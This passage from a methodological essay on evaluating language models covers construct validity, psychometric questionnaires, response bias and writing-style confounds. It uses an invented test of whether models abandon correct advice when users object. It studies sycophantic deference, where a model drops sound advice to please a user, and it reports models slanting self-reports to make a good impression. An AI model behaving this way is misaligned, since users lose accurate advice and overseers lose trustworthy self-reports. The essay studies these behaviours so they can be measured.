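- A claim about scientific questions in general also requires evidence that GPQA scores predict performance on them, such as a correlation with real graduate exams.
- A claim about general reasoning requires all of this and evidence about the construct, including evidence that separates reasoning from memorised knowledge.

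The same scores can therefore support a narrow claim but not a broad one. In the deference evaluation, the evaluator can easily verify that Model A repeated its advice in all 40 prompts. Claiming that it does so in ordinary conversations requires a sample of those conversations, and claiming that it is not deferential requires the kinds of evidence described above.

Salaudeen and colleagues disagree with Messick's view that all validity is ultimately construct validity. They accept a score for predicting the outcome a user cares about if it does so reliably, even when nobody can say what construct it measures. This is sensible for a company that only wants to know how often its chatbot will abandon correct advice, but the score may stop predicting this when the models or users change. They also want stronger evidence when a mistaken claim could do more harm. Their framework identifies the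 kinds of evidence to look for, but people still have to judge how much is enough.

### What 445 benchmarks provided

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how often benchmark developers supply such evidence. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and selected 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark. Twenty-nine experts reviewed the selected papers.

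| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they measure | 78.2% |
| Presented evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

The definitions were contested in 47.8% of cases, as with "harmlessness". 12.3% of benchmarks took all their questions from readily available data, which can distort coverage. For instance, questions from an exam that bans calculators use numbers that are easy to handle, so they are a poor test of arithmetic with large numbers.

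The percentages are approximate, because most papers had only one main reviewer. On the 46 papers reviewed twice, the average chance-corrected agreement was 0.524, which for a yes/no question would mean about 76% raw agreement. Most of the benchmarks had answer keys. Only 17.1% used a model judge for any scoring and 13.0% used human ratings, so the review is indirect evidence about evaluations without reference answers. Defining what such evaluations measure may well be harder.

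Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

- define the phenomenon
- measure it and nothing else
- use a representative set of tasks
- acknowledge the limitations of reused data
- prepare for models having seen the questions in training
- use statistical methods to compare models
- analyse the errors
- justify the benchmark's construct validity.

They apply these to GSM8K, a well-known set of school maths problems, and find it generally valid as a measure of performance on such problems. They ask for more clarity when people interpret the scores as measuring logical reasoning. The recommendation to analyse errors is especially useful for open-ended replies. For example, if most replies with high deference scores apologise but leave the advice unchanged, the evaluator has found, without new data, that the score is rewarding apologies rather than deference.

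### Should models take human tests?

Instead of writing new probes, evaluators often give models a questionnaire that psychologists have already validated on people. Sühr and colleagues argue that this validation doesn't transfer to models. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading would not mean what it means for a person.

Their argument has a precise form. A standard model of a person's answer to item i is

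answer = αᵢ + λᵢ × trait + error

Here αᵢ is the item's baseline, and λᵢ, its loading, is how strongly the answer reflects the trait. Psychologists estimate both from a particular human population. Comparing scores between populations requires measurement invariance, meaning that respondents with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of answers whichever population they belong to. If an item about enjoying parties has a loading of 0.8 in people and zero in language models, a model's answer to it contains no information about extraversion, even though the questionnaire still produces a score.

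An average score similar to that of humans is weak evidence of invariance. In one human sample, average scores for the Big Five personality traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 on a five-point scale. A model that gave the same answer to every item could score in that range, because many questionnaires reverse the scoring of some items.

Some models pass standard checks. *AI Psychometrics* (2026) gave a human questionnaire to four older models and found that each of the questionnaire's three constructs was more closely related to its own items than to the other constructs. But all three constructs came from the same questionnaire, so this check can't rule out a shared method effect. The items could also mean different things in people and in models, even if both pass the check.

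The case against human tests is strong when someone interprets a model's score by human norms without checking invariance. It is a much weaker case against psychometric methods, and Sühr and colleagues themselves recommend factor analysis, nomological networks and experiments for developing new tests. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) similarly warned that developers could program solutions to human intelligence tests, but proposed using psychometrics to design new tests for AI. A human test may also be a reasonable source of items, as long as the evaluator revalidates the items on models.

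These methods are hard to transfer to language models because factor analysis needs many independent subjects. Sühr and colleagues note that one leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many of them were derived from a few originals. Researchers sometimes use repeated runs or assigned personas as subjects instead, but the results then describe how answers vary within one model, which may differ from how they vary between models. Sühr and colleagues also doubt that differently trained models can be assumed to be comparable, so invariance needs checking across models too. Experiments that change one model and compare it with its earlier version are less affected by these problems, because they don't require a representative sample of models.

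## Telling a disposition from response bias in fixed-choice probes

Human questionnaires and many probes written for language models ask for a fixed choice, such as a number on a scale, a yes or no, or one of two labelled options. This makes scoring easy, but a model can give an acceptable answer without responding to the question's content. For example, a model that agrees with every statement will look deferential or stubborn depending on which trait the statements describe.

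Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, found that models often agreed both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted. They gave three models a 50-item personality questionnaire and measured "agree bias", which is 0 for a respondent whose answers to opposite items are consistent and 4 for one who strongly agrees with everything. The average among about a million people was close to 0. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89% of those people, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both scored 1.5.

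### Separating the trait from the bias

The standard remedy is to include reverse-keyed items, on which agreement indicates less of the trait. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, use such items to split each answer into parts:

answer = m + k × (trait − m) + bias + noise

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, and k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The trait moves answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while the bias moves them in the same direction. Averaging over many items removes most of the noise, which leaves

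forward mean = trait + bias

reverse mean = 2m − trait + bias

Subtracting one mean from the other cancels the bias, and adding them cancels the trait:

trait = m + (forward mean − reverse mean) / 2

bias = (forward mean + reverse mean) / 2 − m

Suppose the invented deference evaluation used a questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 5. A forward item might be "I usually drop my advice when a user rejects it", and a reverse item "I usually keep to my advice when a user rejects it". Two models give these results:

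| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Forward mean | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Reverse mean | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Trait | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Bias | 0.9 | −0.2 |

Model A's trait estimate is 3 + 0.6/2 = 3.3, and its bias estimate is 7.8/2 − 3 = 0.9. An evaluator who used only forward items would report 4.2 and conclude that Model A is more deferential than Model B, although Model B has the higher trait estimate. An evaluator who used only reverse items would subtract the mean from 6, report 2.4 and conclude that Model A is fairly firm.

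Ordinary scoring reverses the scale on reverse-keyed items and then averages everything. If p is the share of reverse-keyed items,

reported score = trait + (1 − 2p) × bias

Model A scores 4.2 with no reverse-keyed items, 3.75 when a quarter of the items are reverse-keyed, and 3.3 when half are, because the bias then cancels out.

A trait score can be uninformative even after the bias is removed. A model that answers 5 to every item gets a trait score of 3 and a bias of 2, but the 3 is no evidence that it is moderately deferential, since it would have given the same answers whatever the items were about. The ends of the scale can also distort the scores. A model with a true trait of 4.5 and a bias of 1 should average 5.5 on forward items, but the highest possible answer is 5. If it averages 5 on those and 2.5 on the reverse items, the formulas give a trait of 4.25 and a bias of 0.75. Strong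 bias can therefore make models' traits look more alike than they are.

The formulas also assume that forward and reverse items are equally easy to agree with. If both sets contain mild statements that almost anyone would accept, every respondent will seem to have a positive bias. The shift is the same for every model, so it distorts each model's estimate but not the differences between models.

### Trait and bias in 56 models

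Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five personality questionnaire to 46 open models and 10 proprietary ones. They presented each item in a new conversation, at temperature 0, and compared the results with answers from 20,993 people.

Their main test is the correlation between forward and reverse means across respondents. When respondents differ mostly in the trait, those with high forward means have low reverse means, so the correlation is negative. When they differ mostly in bias, both means rise together and it is positive. If the noise is negligible,

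share of variance due to bias = (1 + correlation) / 2

| | Correlation, across the five traits | Share due to bias |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.82 to −0.69 | 9–16% |
| Models | 0.61 to 0.81 | 81–90% |

Without the five models that gave the same answer to all 300 items, the correlations were 0.55 to 0.74, which puts the share due to bias at 78% to 87%. These figures are approximate because the sample is small. For agreeableness, the 95% interval runs from about 71% to 88%, and the real uncertainty is larger because many of the models are different sizes of the same design. Even so, sampling error is too small to explain the gap between models and people.

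The 81–90% figure describes the raw answers, before the scoring cancels any bias. The neuroticism scale has 33 forward and 27 reverse items, so only a tenth of a model's bias reaches its ordinary score. By the paper's estimates, bias would then account for only about 5% of the combined trait and bias variance in those scores, compared with the full 84% on a scale with no reverse items. The paper's title is therefore a fair description of profiles from unbalanced questionnaires, but it fits profiles from balanced ones much less well.

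A study of differences between models can't show whether any one model has a disposition, so a small trait share doesn't prove that models have no traits. If every developer trained its models to be equally agreeable, the trait variance between models would be zero, even though each model had a stable disposition. Such uniform training probably isn't the main explanation for the small share here, because most of the 56 models had trait estimates near the midpoint.

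Other evidence also suggests that models differ little on these traits. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) tested 244 models from 49 families and found that differences between models made up only 3% of the variance in Big Five scores. Four of the five traits were almost indistinguishable, with correlations of at least 0.92. The study used items adapted for language models, because the human items did not cover the traits adequately for them. Adaptation may not make the answers steadier, though, since Tosato and colleagues found that questionnaires adapted for models were about as unstable as the human versions.

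### Bias in larger and newer models

Among the 46 open models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters, larger models had only slightly smaller biases. The correlations between the magnitude of the bias and the logarithm of parameter count were between −0.14 and −0.25, and none was statistically significant. With 46 models, though, a correlation of −0.25 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.50 to 0.04, so the data don't rule out a moderate decline.

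The proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, significantly so for agreeableness and neuroticism. Their median bias matched the human median for agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice as high for openness and extraversion. Comparing them with individual people makes the models look somewhat less biased by contrast, because noise in people's answers inflates their apparent bias. When Meyer and colleagues compared the models with the average human respondent instead, the models were more biased on every trait.

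More capable models therefore seem to show less response bias, but the evidence is thin. The panel included only ten proprietary models, among them three versions each of Claude and GPT-5.4, and their developers have since released stronger ones. Evaluators should measure a current model's bias rather than assume that it has disappeared or that it is as large as in this panel.

### Why a biased scale looks reliable

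A response bias makes forward-keyed items correlate, as a trait would, so it raises internal consistency. Suppose the trait accounts for 10% of the variance between models in a single answer, bias for 50% and noise for 40%. After reverse-keyed items are rescored, two items keyed the same way correlate at 0.10 + 0.50 = 0.60, while two keyed in opposite ways correlate at 0.10 − 0.50 = −0.40.

A test with ten forward-keyed items has an average inter-item correlation of 0.60 and a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94. If five of the items are reverse-keyed, the 20 pairs keyed in the same direction correlate at 0.60 and the 25 pairs keyed in opposite directions correlate at −0.40. The average correlation falls to 0.04 and alpha to 0.32, although the models have not changed. If the responses reflected no trait at all, alpha would be negative.

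Meyer and colleagues found this pattern across 29 instruments. Five were the Big Five scales, and the other 24 measured attitudes to risk through questionnaires and choices between gambles. On instruments with few or no reverse items, the average correlation between items was 0.61 and alpha was 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was near zero, and alpha fell as low as −0.52 on one task. The share of reverse items correlated with the average correlation between items at −0.95 in models and −0.41 in people. People were also less consistent than models on the forward-only instruments and more consistent on the balanced ones, which would be expected if people's answers depended more on the trait.

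The instruments differ in more than their keying, so the −0.95 could in principle have another cause. Meyer and colleagues tested several:

- They varied whether models saw earlier items, whether answers came from generated text or from token probabilities, and the order of the options. The correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95 in all ten conditions.
- They compared models above and below 7.5 billion parameters and found almost no difference.
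- Reverse items often contain a "not", which models can misread. Leaving out the negated items barely changed the correlations between forward and reverse means on the personality questionnaire.

The same problem affects tasks that ask a model to choose rather than describe itself. If the risky gamble is always option B, a model that always picks B appears to prefer risk. Making A the risky option in half the problems helps separate the two, because a real preference for risk then produces a mixture of As and Bs. Bias was larger on the risk instruments than on the personality ones (0.51 against 0.30 on the paper's common scale), so using a behavioural task instead of a self-report does not necessarily reduce bias. In one gambling task, however, the position of the risky option varied with whether the gambles involved gains or losses, so some of the apparent bias could be a real reaction to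 losses.

Meyer and colleagues also suggest reversing the answer scale on half the items, an easier remedy than rewriting them. Nobody has tested this yet. Reversing the scale on every item did not help.

### Biases in both directions

The direction of response bias varies between models, so evaluators can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount. The three models Sühr and colleagues tested were all biased towards agreement, but of the 56 models in the later study, some were biased towards agreement and others towards disagreement. Studies of yes/no questions have had similar results. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), Braun asked nearly 38,000 variations of survey-style questions and found a bias towards "no" in English, the opposite of the usual human tendency. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that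 some models lean strongly towards yes and others strongly towards no.

These results count against sycophancy as a general explanation, since a sycophantic model should mostly agree. A model's bias is fairly stable within one inventory but less so between questionnaires and choice tasks, so an evaluator has to estimate it separately for each model and format.

### Answers that sound good

Reverse-keyed items can't correct for a preference for desirable answers. A model with this preference will agree that it is kind and disagree that it is rude, as a kind model would. If d is the shift towards the desirable end of the trait, half the difference between mean agreement with forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items gives trait + d, and the two can't be separated from that score.

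*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) compared two question formats. Nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, played 50 invented people with specified personalities. They answered once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to make the best possible impression. When the models rated one statement at a time, the second instruction shifted all 45 combinations of model and trait significantly in the desirable direction. Only 4 of the 45 still shifted significantly when the models had to choose the more accurate of two almost equally desirable statements about different traits.

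The paired scores matched the specified personalities somewhat less well, though most correlations stayed above 0.50. Part of the drop may be because the paired format collected half as many answers. The experiment shows that pairing limits deliberate faking, but it doesn't measure how much models distort their answers without being told to. Zierahn and colleagues' comparison of models before and after alignment training suggests that they do, because the training moved scores towards desirable traits. But the training could also have changed the models' actual tendencies, and a questionnaire alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

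### Reactions to particular words

Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, found differences between models that bias doesn't explain. Ten open models rated 107,083 words on 14 scales, such as how funny a word is or how masculine its meaning. Each model rated each word five times per scale, for a total of about 74.9 million ratings. Kriegmair and Wulff split each rating much as generalizability theory would:

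rating = overall average + word + model + word × model + residual

The word term, which is the consensus among models, accounted for 32.1% of the variance on average. The interaction, which is a model's own reaction to a particular word, accounted for 16.9% on average, ranging from 4.8% for how positive a word is to 34.0% for its association with men or women. The remaining half or so came from variation between runs and the model term, which is bias, a model's tendency to rate every word higher or lower.

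The interaction is not an artefact of the calculation. When Kriegmair and Wulff simulated ratings with no interaction, the same analysis attributed less than 0.033% of the variance to one. They also tried to predict a model's unusual reactions on one scale from unusual reactions on the other 13. The model's own reactions explained 1.74 to 3.43 times as much variance as another model's.

Some of the 16.9% may still come from how models use the scale. A model that favours extreme ratings will rate high words higher and low words lower, and the model term can't absorb this. Such stretching would presumably make one model's deviations about as useful for prediction as another's, so it doesn't easily explain the ratios above. A model may also give a default middle rating to words it barely knows. Its deviations would then fall on the same words on every scale, and would be weak evidence of how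 it judges anything.

### Why the two findings are compatible

Dirk Wulff is an author of both papers, and they don't conflict. Two invented models, C and D, show how bias can dominate overall scores while models still react differently to individual items:

| Item | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Forward 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Forward 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Reverse 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Reverse 2 | 2 | 4 |

Both models have a forward mean of 4 and a reverse mean of 3, so both have a trait of 3.5 and a bias of 0.5. Yet their answers differ by two points on every item. The trait-and-bias model treats these differences as noise, and one answer per item is not enough to show whether they would recur. Kriegmair and Wulff collected five ratings per word, so they could separate recurring reactions from random variation.

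The percentages also have different denominators, so subtracting one from the other or calling one bigger would be meaningless. The 81–90% is a share of the trait and bias variance between models, excluding reactions to individual items. The 16.9% is a share of all the variance in the ratings, including differences between words that appear in every model's ratings.

A recurring reaction to certain items could be a narrow disposition. Two models might defer to users equally on average, but one mostly on diet and the other mostly on money. To count as a disposition, the reaction would have to persist when the wording changes, but Kriegmair and Wulff used only one prompt per scale. They also leave open whether the patterns hold in a fuller context and whether they predict models' behavior.

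### The case for valid personality scores

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, make the most detailed case that personality tests can work on models. They gave 18 models a 44-item personality questionnaire, the 300-item one that Meyer and colleagues later used, and 11 tests of related qualities such as aggression. The statistics require many respondents, so they combined 50 short self-descriptions with five instructions and five ways of presenting the answer options, and counted each of the 1,250 resulting prompts as a respondent.

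GPT-4o did well on the checks that Campbell and Fiske proposed. Its scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.90 on average, which was 0.48 higher than the correlations between different traits and above the 0.40 gap needed to pass. The largest Llama 2 model without instruction training had an average correlation of 0.00 between the questionnaires, while its chat version had 0.82. In most of the larger instruction-trained models, scores also related to the other tests roughly as they do in people, with higher agreeableness scores accompanying lower aggression scores, for example.

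Directional bias can't explain these results. The long questionnaire is nearly balanced, so bias alone would give an alpha around zero or below, but some of the instruction-trained models had alphas above 0.90. When models were told to show one of nine levels of a trait, their scores closely tracked the assigned level, with average correlations of at least 0.80 for 11 of 12 models.

It is harder to say what these scores measure. The respondents were 1,250 versions of one model, each instructed to answer as a described person would. An actor who played 1,250 characters consistently would pass the same checks, and the results would reveal little about the actor. Both questionnaires also relied on self-report and used the same prompts, which could have raised the correlation between them.

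GPT-3.5 could do badly in one study and fairly well in the other because its answers can be too high overall and still change sensibly with the prompt. Sühr and colleagues found that it agreed with opposite statements when it had no character to play. Serapio-García and colleagues found that its scores on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.84 across prompts, but that its traits were not well separated, with a gap of only 0.28. When Sühr and colleagues gave their three models characters to play, none reproduced the five separate traits found in people.

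The published version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), limits its claim to some models under specific prompting configurations. That claim is well supported, and it is useful to a company that wants its tutoring chatbot to keep up a patient character, because the company needs to measure that character. But an evaluator can't use it to determine how patient the model is without an assigned character, or whether it is more patient than a competitor's.

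### Recognising a model from its answers

In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested nine models without giving them a character to play. Each model answered 157 items from seven questionnaires on personality, morality and social attitudes, five times each in Chinese and in English. Classifiers trained on four of the five rounds identified the model behind each set of answers in the fifth with about 81% to 83% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. Classifiers trained in one language and tested in the other reached up to 78%.

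The answers contain something stable that differs between models. The models also differed significantly on 19 of the 20 traits. This is consistent with the 3% that Zierahn and colleagues reported, because repeated runs of the same few models can make even small differences statistically significant.

A classifier that identifies models from their answers can use any stable difference between them, including response bias. Suppose three models answer every item with 2, 4 and 5 respectively. A program could identify each model from a single answer, yet all three would score 3 on the trait if the questionnaire were balanced, with half its items reverse-scored. Accurate classification across languages doesn't rule out response bias, because a preference for the number 4 would persist when the items are translated.

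In Shao and colleagues' study, classifiers that knew only which items a model had not validly answered, and not its scores on any of the 20 traits, still named the right model about 67% to 78% of the time. An item had no valid answer if the model said it didn't apply, refused to answer, or gave an unusable reply. The share of such items ranged from 1.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 37.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2. These differences may reflect how developers train models to talk about themselves, or how well models follow a format.

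The scored answers have a related problem, because the team resubmitted an item up to four times when a model gave no valid answer and kept the first number it received. A model that marked an item inapplicable 80% of the time would still receive a score on it in 67% of cases (1 − 0.8⁵), so the recorded profile would contain answers that the model rarely gives.

Shao and colleagues describe their results as reproducible response patterns that depend on the language and the prompt, not as human-like traits, and the evidence supports that description. Whatever their cause, such patterns are useful for detecting that a provider has changed a model. The same caution about inferring traits applies to programs that recognise models by their prose.

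A model can also have a trait that doesn't distinguish it from other models. Two equally deferential models may both defer to users in every setting, but a classifier can't use deference to tell them apart. An evaluator could instead test for the trait by checking convergent validity with two balanced sets of deference items that use different statements and answer formats. If all the models are equally deferential, the evaluator can't compare rankings, but each model's two estimates should still agree, and both should rise when the evaluator instructs the model to defer more readily.

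## Telling a disposition from a writing habit in open answers

A model that answers in its own words can't favor one end of a rating scale. But writing habits can be as stable as dispositions, so repeating the 40 deference prompts can't show whether Model A's high score reflects a tendency to give in or only a habit of apologizing.

To tell a disposition from a writing habit, an evaluator has to change the style of an answer and keep its substance, or do the reverse. A model with a disposition to defer should change its recommendation when the user objects, even when it writes in another style. If the model only has a habit of apologising, the apparent deference should disappear once someone rewrites the reply in another style without changing its content. The table lists the expected results of five tests.

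| Test | If the model gives up its advice | If it only apologises | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the replies in a neutral style | Deference score stays high | Score falls | Rewriting alters the meaning |
| Ask the model for another style | It still drops the advice | Advice stays, with or without apologies | The request also changes the advice |
| Score the recommendation alone | High score | Low score | Hedged advice fits no category |
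| Reverse the situation | Recommendation follows the user both times | Recommendation doesn't follow the user | The two situations aren't equally balanced |
| Hide the model's identity | No change | No change | Raters recognise the style |

Hiding the model's identity removes the explanation that raters see what they expect from a model they know, but it can't separate a disposition from a writing habit.

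### How distinctive models' prose is

Writing habits are strong enough to identify a model. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) collected 11,000 replies from each of five 2024 chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and trained a classifier to identify which model wrote each reply. The classifier was right 97.1% of the time on replies it had not seen, compared with 20% for guessing. With only the first word fragment of each reply, accuracy was about 50%.

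The team then altered the replies in several ways and trained a new classifier on each version.

| Version of the replies | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation or formatting | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the words masked | 73.1% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |
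| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

Sun and colleagues conclude from the paraphrases and translations that the models differ in content as well as style. Kriegmair and Wulff argue from the same results that the classifier relies mostly on surface style, which they consider the machine counterpart of a person's response style.

The results don't settle whether the classifier detects a disposition or a writing habit, because it can succeed using any one of several clues in the replies. Vocabulary alone is enough, as the scrambled replies show, but the Chinese translations show that the original English words aren't necessary. What survives translation could be a difference in judgement, or it could be the number of examples in a reply or the presence of a closing summary. Accuracy drops to 58.1% on one-paragraph summaries, which should keep the main point of a reply. This suggests that the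 classifier relies largely on detail and arrangement, but summaries are also shorter and so contain fewer clues of any kind.

Training can copy writing habits from one model to another. When Sun and colleagues trained two base models on the same dialogues written by ChatGPT, a classifier's accuracy in telling the models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. If two models sound equally apologetic, they may have learned to write that way from similar text. They may also have learned a disposition from it, so a shared origin doesn't show whether the models share a disposition or only a writing habit.

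### Rewriting the replies in one neutral style

For the rewriting test, the evaluator first lists what each new version must keep, such as the recommendation, the reasons, any conditions and the degree of confidence. A rewriter who doesn't know which model wrote which reply then rewrites all the replies in the same plain style, without greetings, praise or apologies. A second person compares the versions and marks any change in the advice. New raters who haven't seen the originals score the results with the same one-line question.

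Suppose raters originally gave Model A an average of 4.0 and Model B an average of 2.0, and the rewritten replies average 1.2 and 2.0. Model B never apologised, so the rewriting did not change its score. Model A's score came almost entirely from its apologies, and without them it ranks below Model B.

The evaluator can learn more by also adding apologies to replies that had none. That gives four kinds of reply, with invented average scores:

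| | No apology | Apology |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the advice | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| Drops the advice | 2.8 | 4.8 |

An apology raises the score by 2.8 points when the model keeps its advice and by 2.0 when it drops the advice, an average of 2.4. Dropping the advice raises the score by 1.6 points without an apology and by 0.8 with one, an average of 1.2. These raters give an apology twice as much weight as the behaviour the evaluation is meant to measure. In a test of this kind, Isley and colleagues made forum comments more considerate, and sycophancy scores rose although nearly all the verdicts stayed the same.

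The main danger is that rewriting a reply changes its meaning. A model might write that resigning could work out but that it would lean towards waiting. A rewriter who reduces this to "wait for a signed contract" removes a partial concession along with the soft tone. Replies like Model A's carry another risk because "You're right" is followed by the same advice that the user rejected. A language model asked to rewrite such a reply as a coherent paragraph might resolve the contradiction in the user's favour. If that happened in two of the 40 replies and moved each score from 1 to 5, the average would rise by 0.2 points.

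Rewriting can also remove too little, as the 91.4% accuracy on paraphrases shows. To check for this, an evaluator can train a classifier to tell the two models apart using only rewritten replies in which both recommend the same thing. If it succeeds, the replies still differ in some way that raters might notice. The difference may be in the reasons given, which the rewriting was supposed to keep, so the evaluator has to examine what the classifier is using.

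### A trained judge and rewritten critiques

The same test works on judges. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) describes training Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model, to rate critiques of philosophical arguments as the LMCA dataset's experts do. The model answers with a single digit from 0 to 9, and its rating is the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability it gives each one. The team trained and tested it on five different splits of the data. Training closed about half of the gap in ranking errors between the original model and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8.

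The judge may have improved by learning to mark down prose that sounds like a language model's, rather than by learning to assess arguments. Most of the improvement was on weak critiques, many of them written by language models. In one test set, the expert had rated 58 model-written critiques and 42 human-written ones 0.1 or lower. Before training, the judge gave 0.9 or more to 29% of the model-written critiques and 10% of the human-written ones. After training, it gave none of them such a high rating.

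The team therefore had the judge rate rewritten versions of the critiques, and it still outperformed the untrained model. This is good evidence that the judge had not just memorised the wording of the training examples. It is weaker evidence about style in general, because the untrained model's ratings also barely changed after the rewriting. If fluent phrasing had misled the untrained model, and rewriting had removed that phrasing, its ratings of the weak critiques should have fallen. Either the arguments themselves misled it, or some feature that survived the rewriting did. The team acknowledges that superficial cues can survive a paraphrase. It also points out that judge models had screened the model-written critiques before they entered the dataset, so the weak ones may be unusually good at fooling judges.

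Translation into Mandarin is a harder test, and the trained judge did worse on two of the five divisions. The team suspects that it stopped the training too early. For one division, the team trained the judge for twelve passes through the data instead of three, and the ranking error on Mandarin critiques fell from 0.084 to 0.055. But three passes had already improved the Mandarin ratings on that division, so it apparently wasn't one of the two where the judge did worse.

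A more direct test would separate style from quality. People could write strong critiques in a typical chatbot style and weak ones in a clumsy human style. A judge that has learned to assess arguments should still agree with the experts, but one that has learned to assess prose should misjudge many of the critiques.

### Asking the model for a different style

Editing the replies can distort their content, so the evaluator can instead ask the model to write differently, for example as a terse note, a formal letter or a list. If Model B drops its advice in 20 of the 40 prompts when it writes freely and in 19 when it writes terse notes, its usual style is not causing it to drop the advice.

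Models keep many of their writing habits even when they follow such requests. When Sun and colleagues asked four smaller models for a single paragraph of at most 100 words, their classifier's accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 93.0%. Asking for plain text without formatting reduced it to 91.4%. The models had followed the instructions in both cases.

A request for a style can also change the substance. "Be blunt" sounds like permission to disagree, so a model that stands firm after reading it may be following the instruction. "Be warm" may encourage agreement. The evaluator should include styles that suggest neither firmness nor agreement, such as bullet points, and compare the recommendations across all of them. If only the blunt version changes the advice, the cause is probably the meaning of "blunt" rather than the change of style.

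### Scoring the recommendation alone

Raters never see an apology in this test, so they can't react to one. A reader or a classifier records only what each reply finally recommends: waiting, resigning now, either, or nothing clear. The evaluator then counts how often each model abandoned its original advice, which is 0 times in 40 for Model A and 20 in 40 for Model B.

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, used this approach to measure political leanings. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* cites the study as a first step towards measures suited to language models, because it infers a position from open replies to many versions of each question. The team took 89 political statements from the World Values Survey, an established research survey, and the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz. GPT-4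 wrote two more versions of each statement, one reworded and one with its politics reversed. The team presented all three versions in ten ways, such as asking for a response, asking for an opinion or giving the statement alone. Nine of the ten allowed a free-text answer. Eleven models answered each combination three times, giving 88,110 replies.

A classifier labelled each reply as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated. Leaving out the unrelated ones,

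net agreement = share of replies that agree − share that disagree

leaning = (net agreement with right-wing statements − net agreement with left-wing statements) / 2

The result runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Suppose a model agrees with 70% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%. It agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 50%. Its net agreement is 0.5 with the left and −0.2 with the right, so its leaning is −0.35. A model that agrees with everything scores (1 − 1) / 2, or 0, so the measure doesn't count a habit of agreeing as a political position.

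Models trained to follow instructions generally leaned left, while the base models they came from scored close to zero. No model clearly leaned right. These models are old, and the study is now more useful as evidence about the method. The base version of Llama 2 7B leaned moderately left when asked for its opinion and strongly right when asked to "please respond". An evaluator who used only one of these introductions would have reported a leaning that the other contradicts. Apart from GPT-3.5, the instruction-trained models changed less with the introduction.

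The choice of statements also mattered. Judging by the reported rank correlations, the survey and the quiz put about 80% of pairs of models in the same order on cultural issues and about 85% on economic ones. GPT-3.5 agreed with a quiz statement that people who refuse work should not expect society's support, and with a survey statement that government should do more to provide for everyone. This could be a habit of agreeing, or a coherent view that support should be generous but conditional. Reversing each statement helps to tell which.

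Two members of the team checked the classifier against 264 replies they had labelled by hand. Before they resolved their differences, their labels agreed with a kappa of 0.68. The classifier matched their labels well (F1 of 0.93, where 1 is perfect), but only after the team discarded every reply on which its confidence was below 0.9, which removed about a third of the data.

Discarding uncertain cases could distort the results if many of them are hedged replies, which are presumably harder to classify. Suppose a model agrees with left-wing statements in 40 replies, disagrees in 10 and hedges in 50. Its net agreement is 0.30 if the evaluator counts the hedged replies as neutral, but 0.60 if the evaluator discards them all, which makes the model look twice as partisan. Evaluators should report how many replies they discarded for each model, since a model that hedges often will lose more.

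In the deference evaluation, conditional advice, such as to wait unless the user has six months' savings, is hard to classify with any short list of labels. If the original advice had no such condition, adding one after the user objects is a partial retreat and should have its own label.

### Reversing the situation

Reversing a statement can distinguish a model's position from a habit of agreeing, and reversing a conversation can do the same for its behaviour. The evaluator writes the assistant's earlier advice into the conversation, and the model writes the next reply. In one version, the assistant has advised waiting and the user wants to resign now, while in the other, the assistant has advised resigning now and the user wants to wait.

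| What determines the recommendation | User wants to resign | User wants to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Deference to the user | Resign | Wait |
| A settled view of the question | Wait | Wait |
| A tendency to repeat earlier advice | Wait | Resign |

The original evaluation contains only the first version, in which a settled view and repetition lead to the same reply. With only the second version, deference would look like a settled view. A model has to answer both versions before we can tell a settled view, repetition and deference apart. An apology that appears in both replies, whatever the recommendation, is probably a habit.

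The evaluator can also have the user accept the advice. If Model A still begins its reply with "You're right, I'm sorry" after the user thanks it, the phrase isn't a reaction to being rejected.

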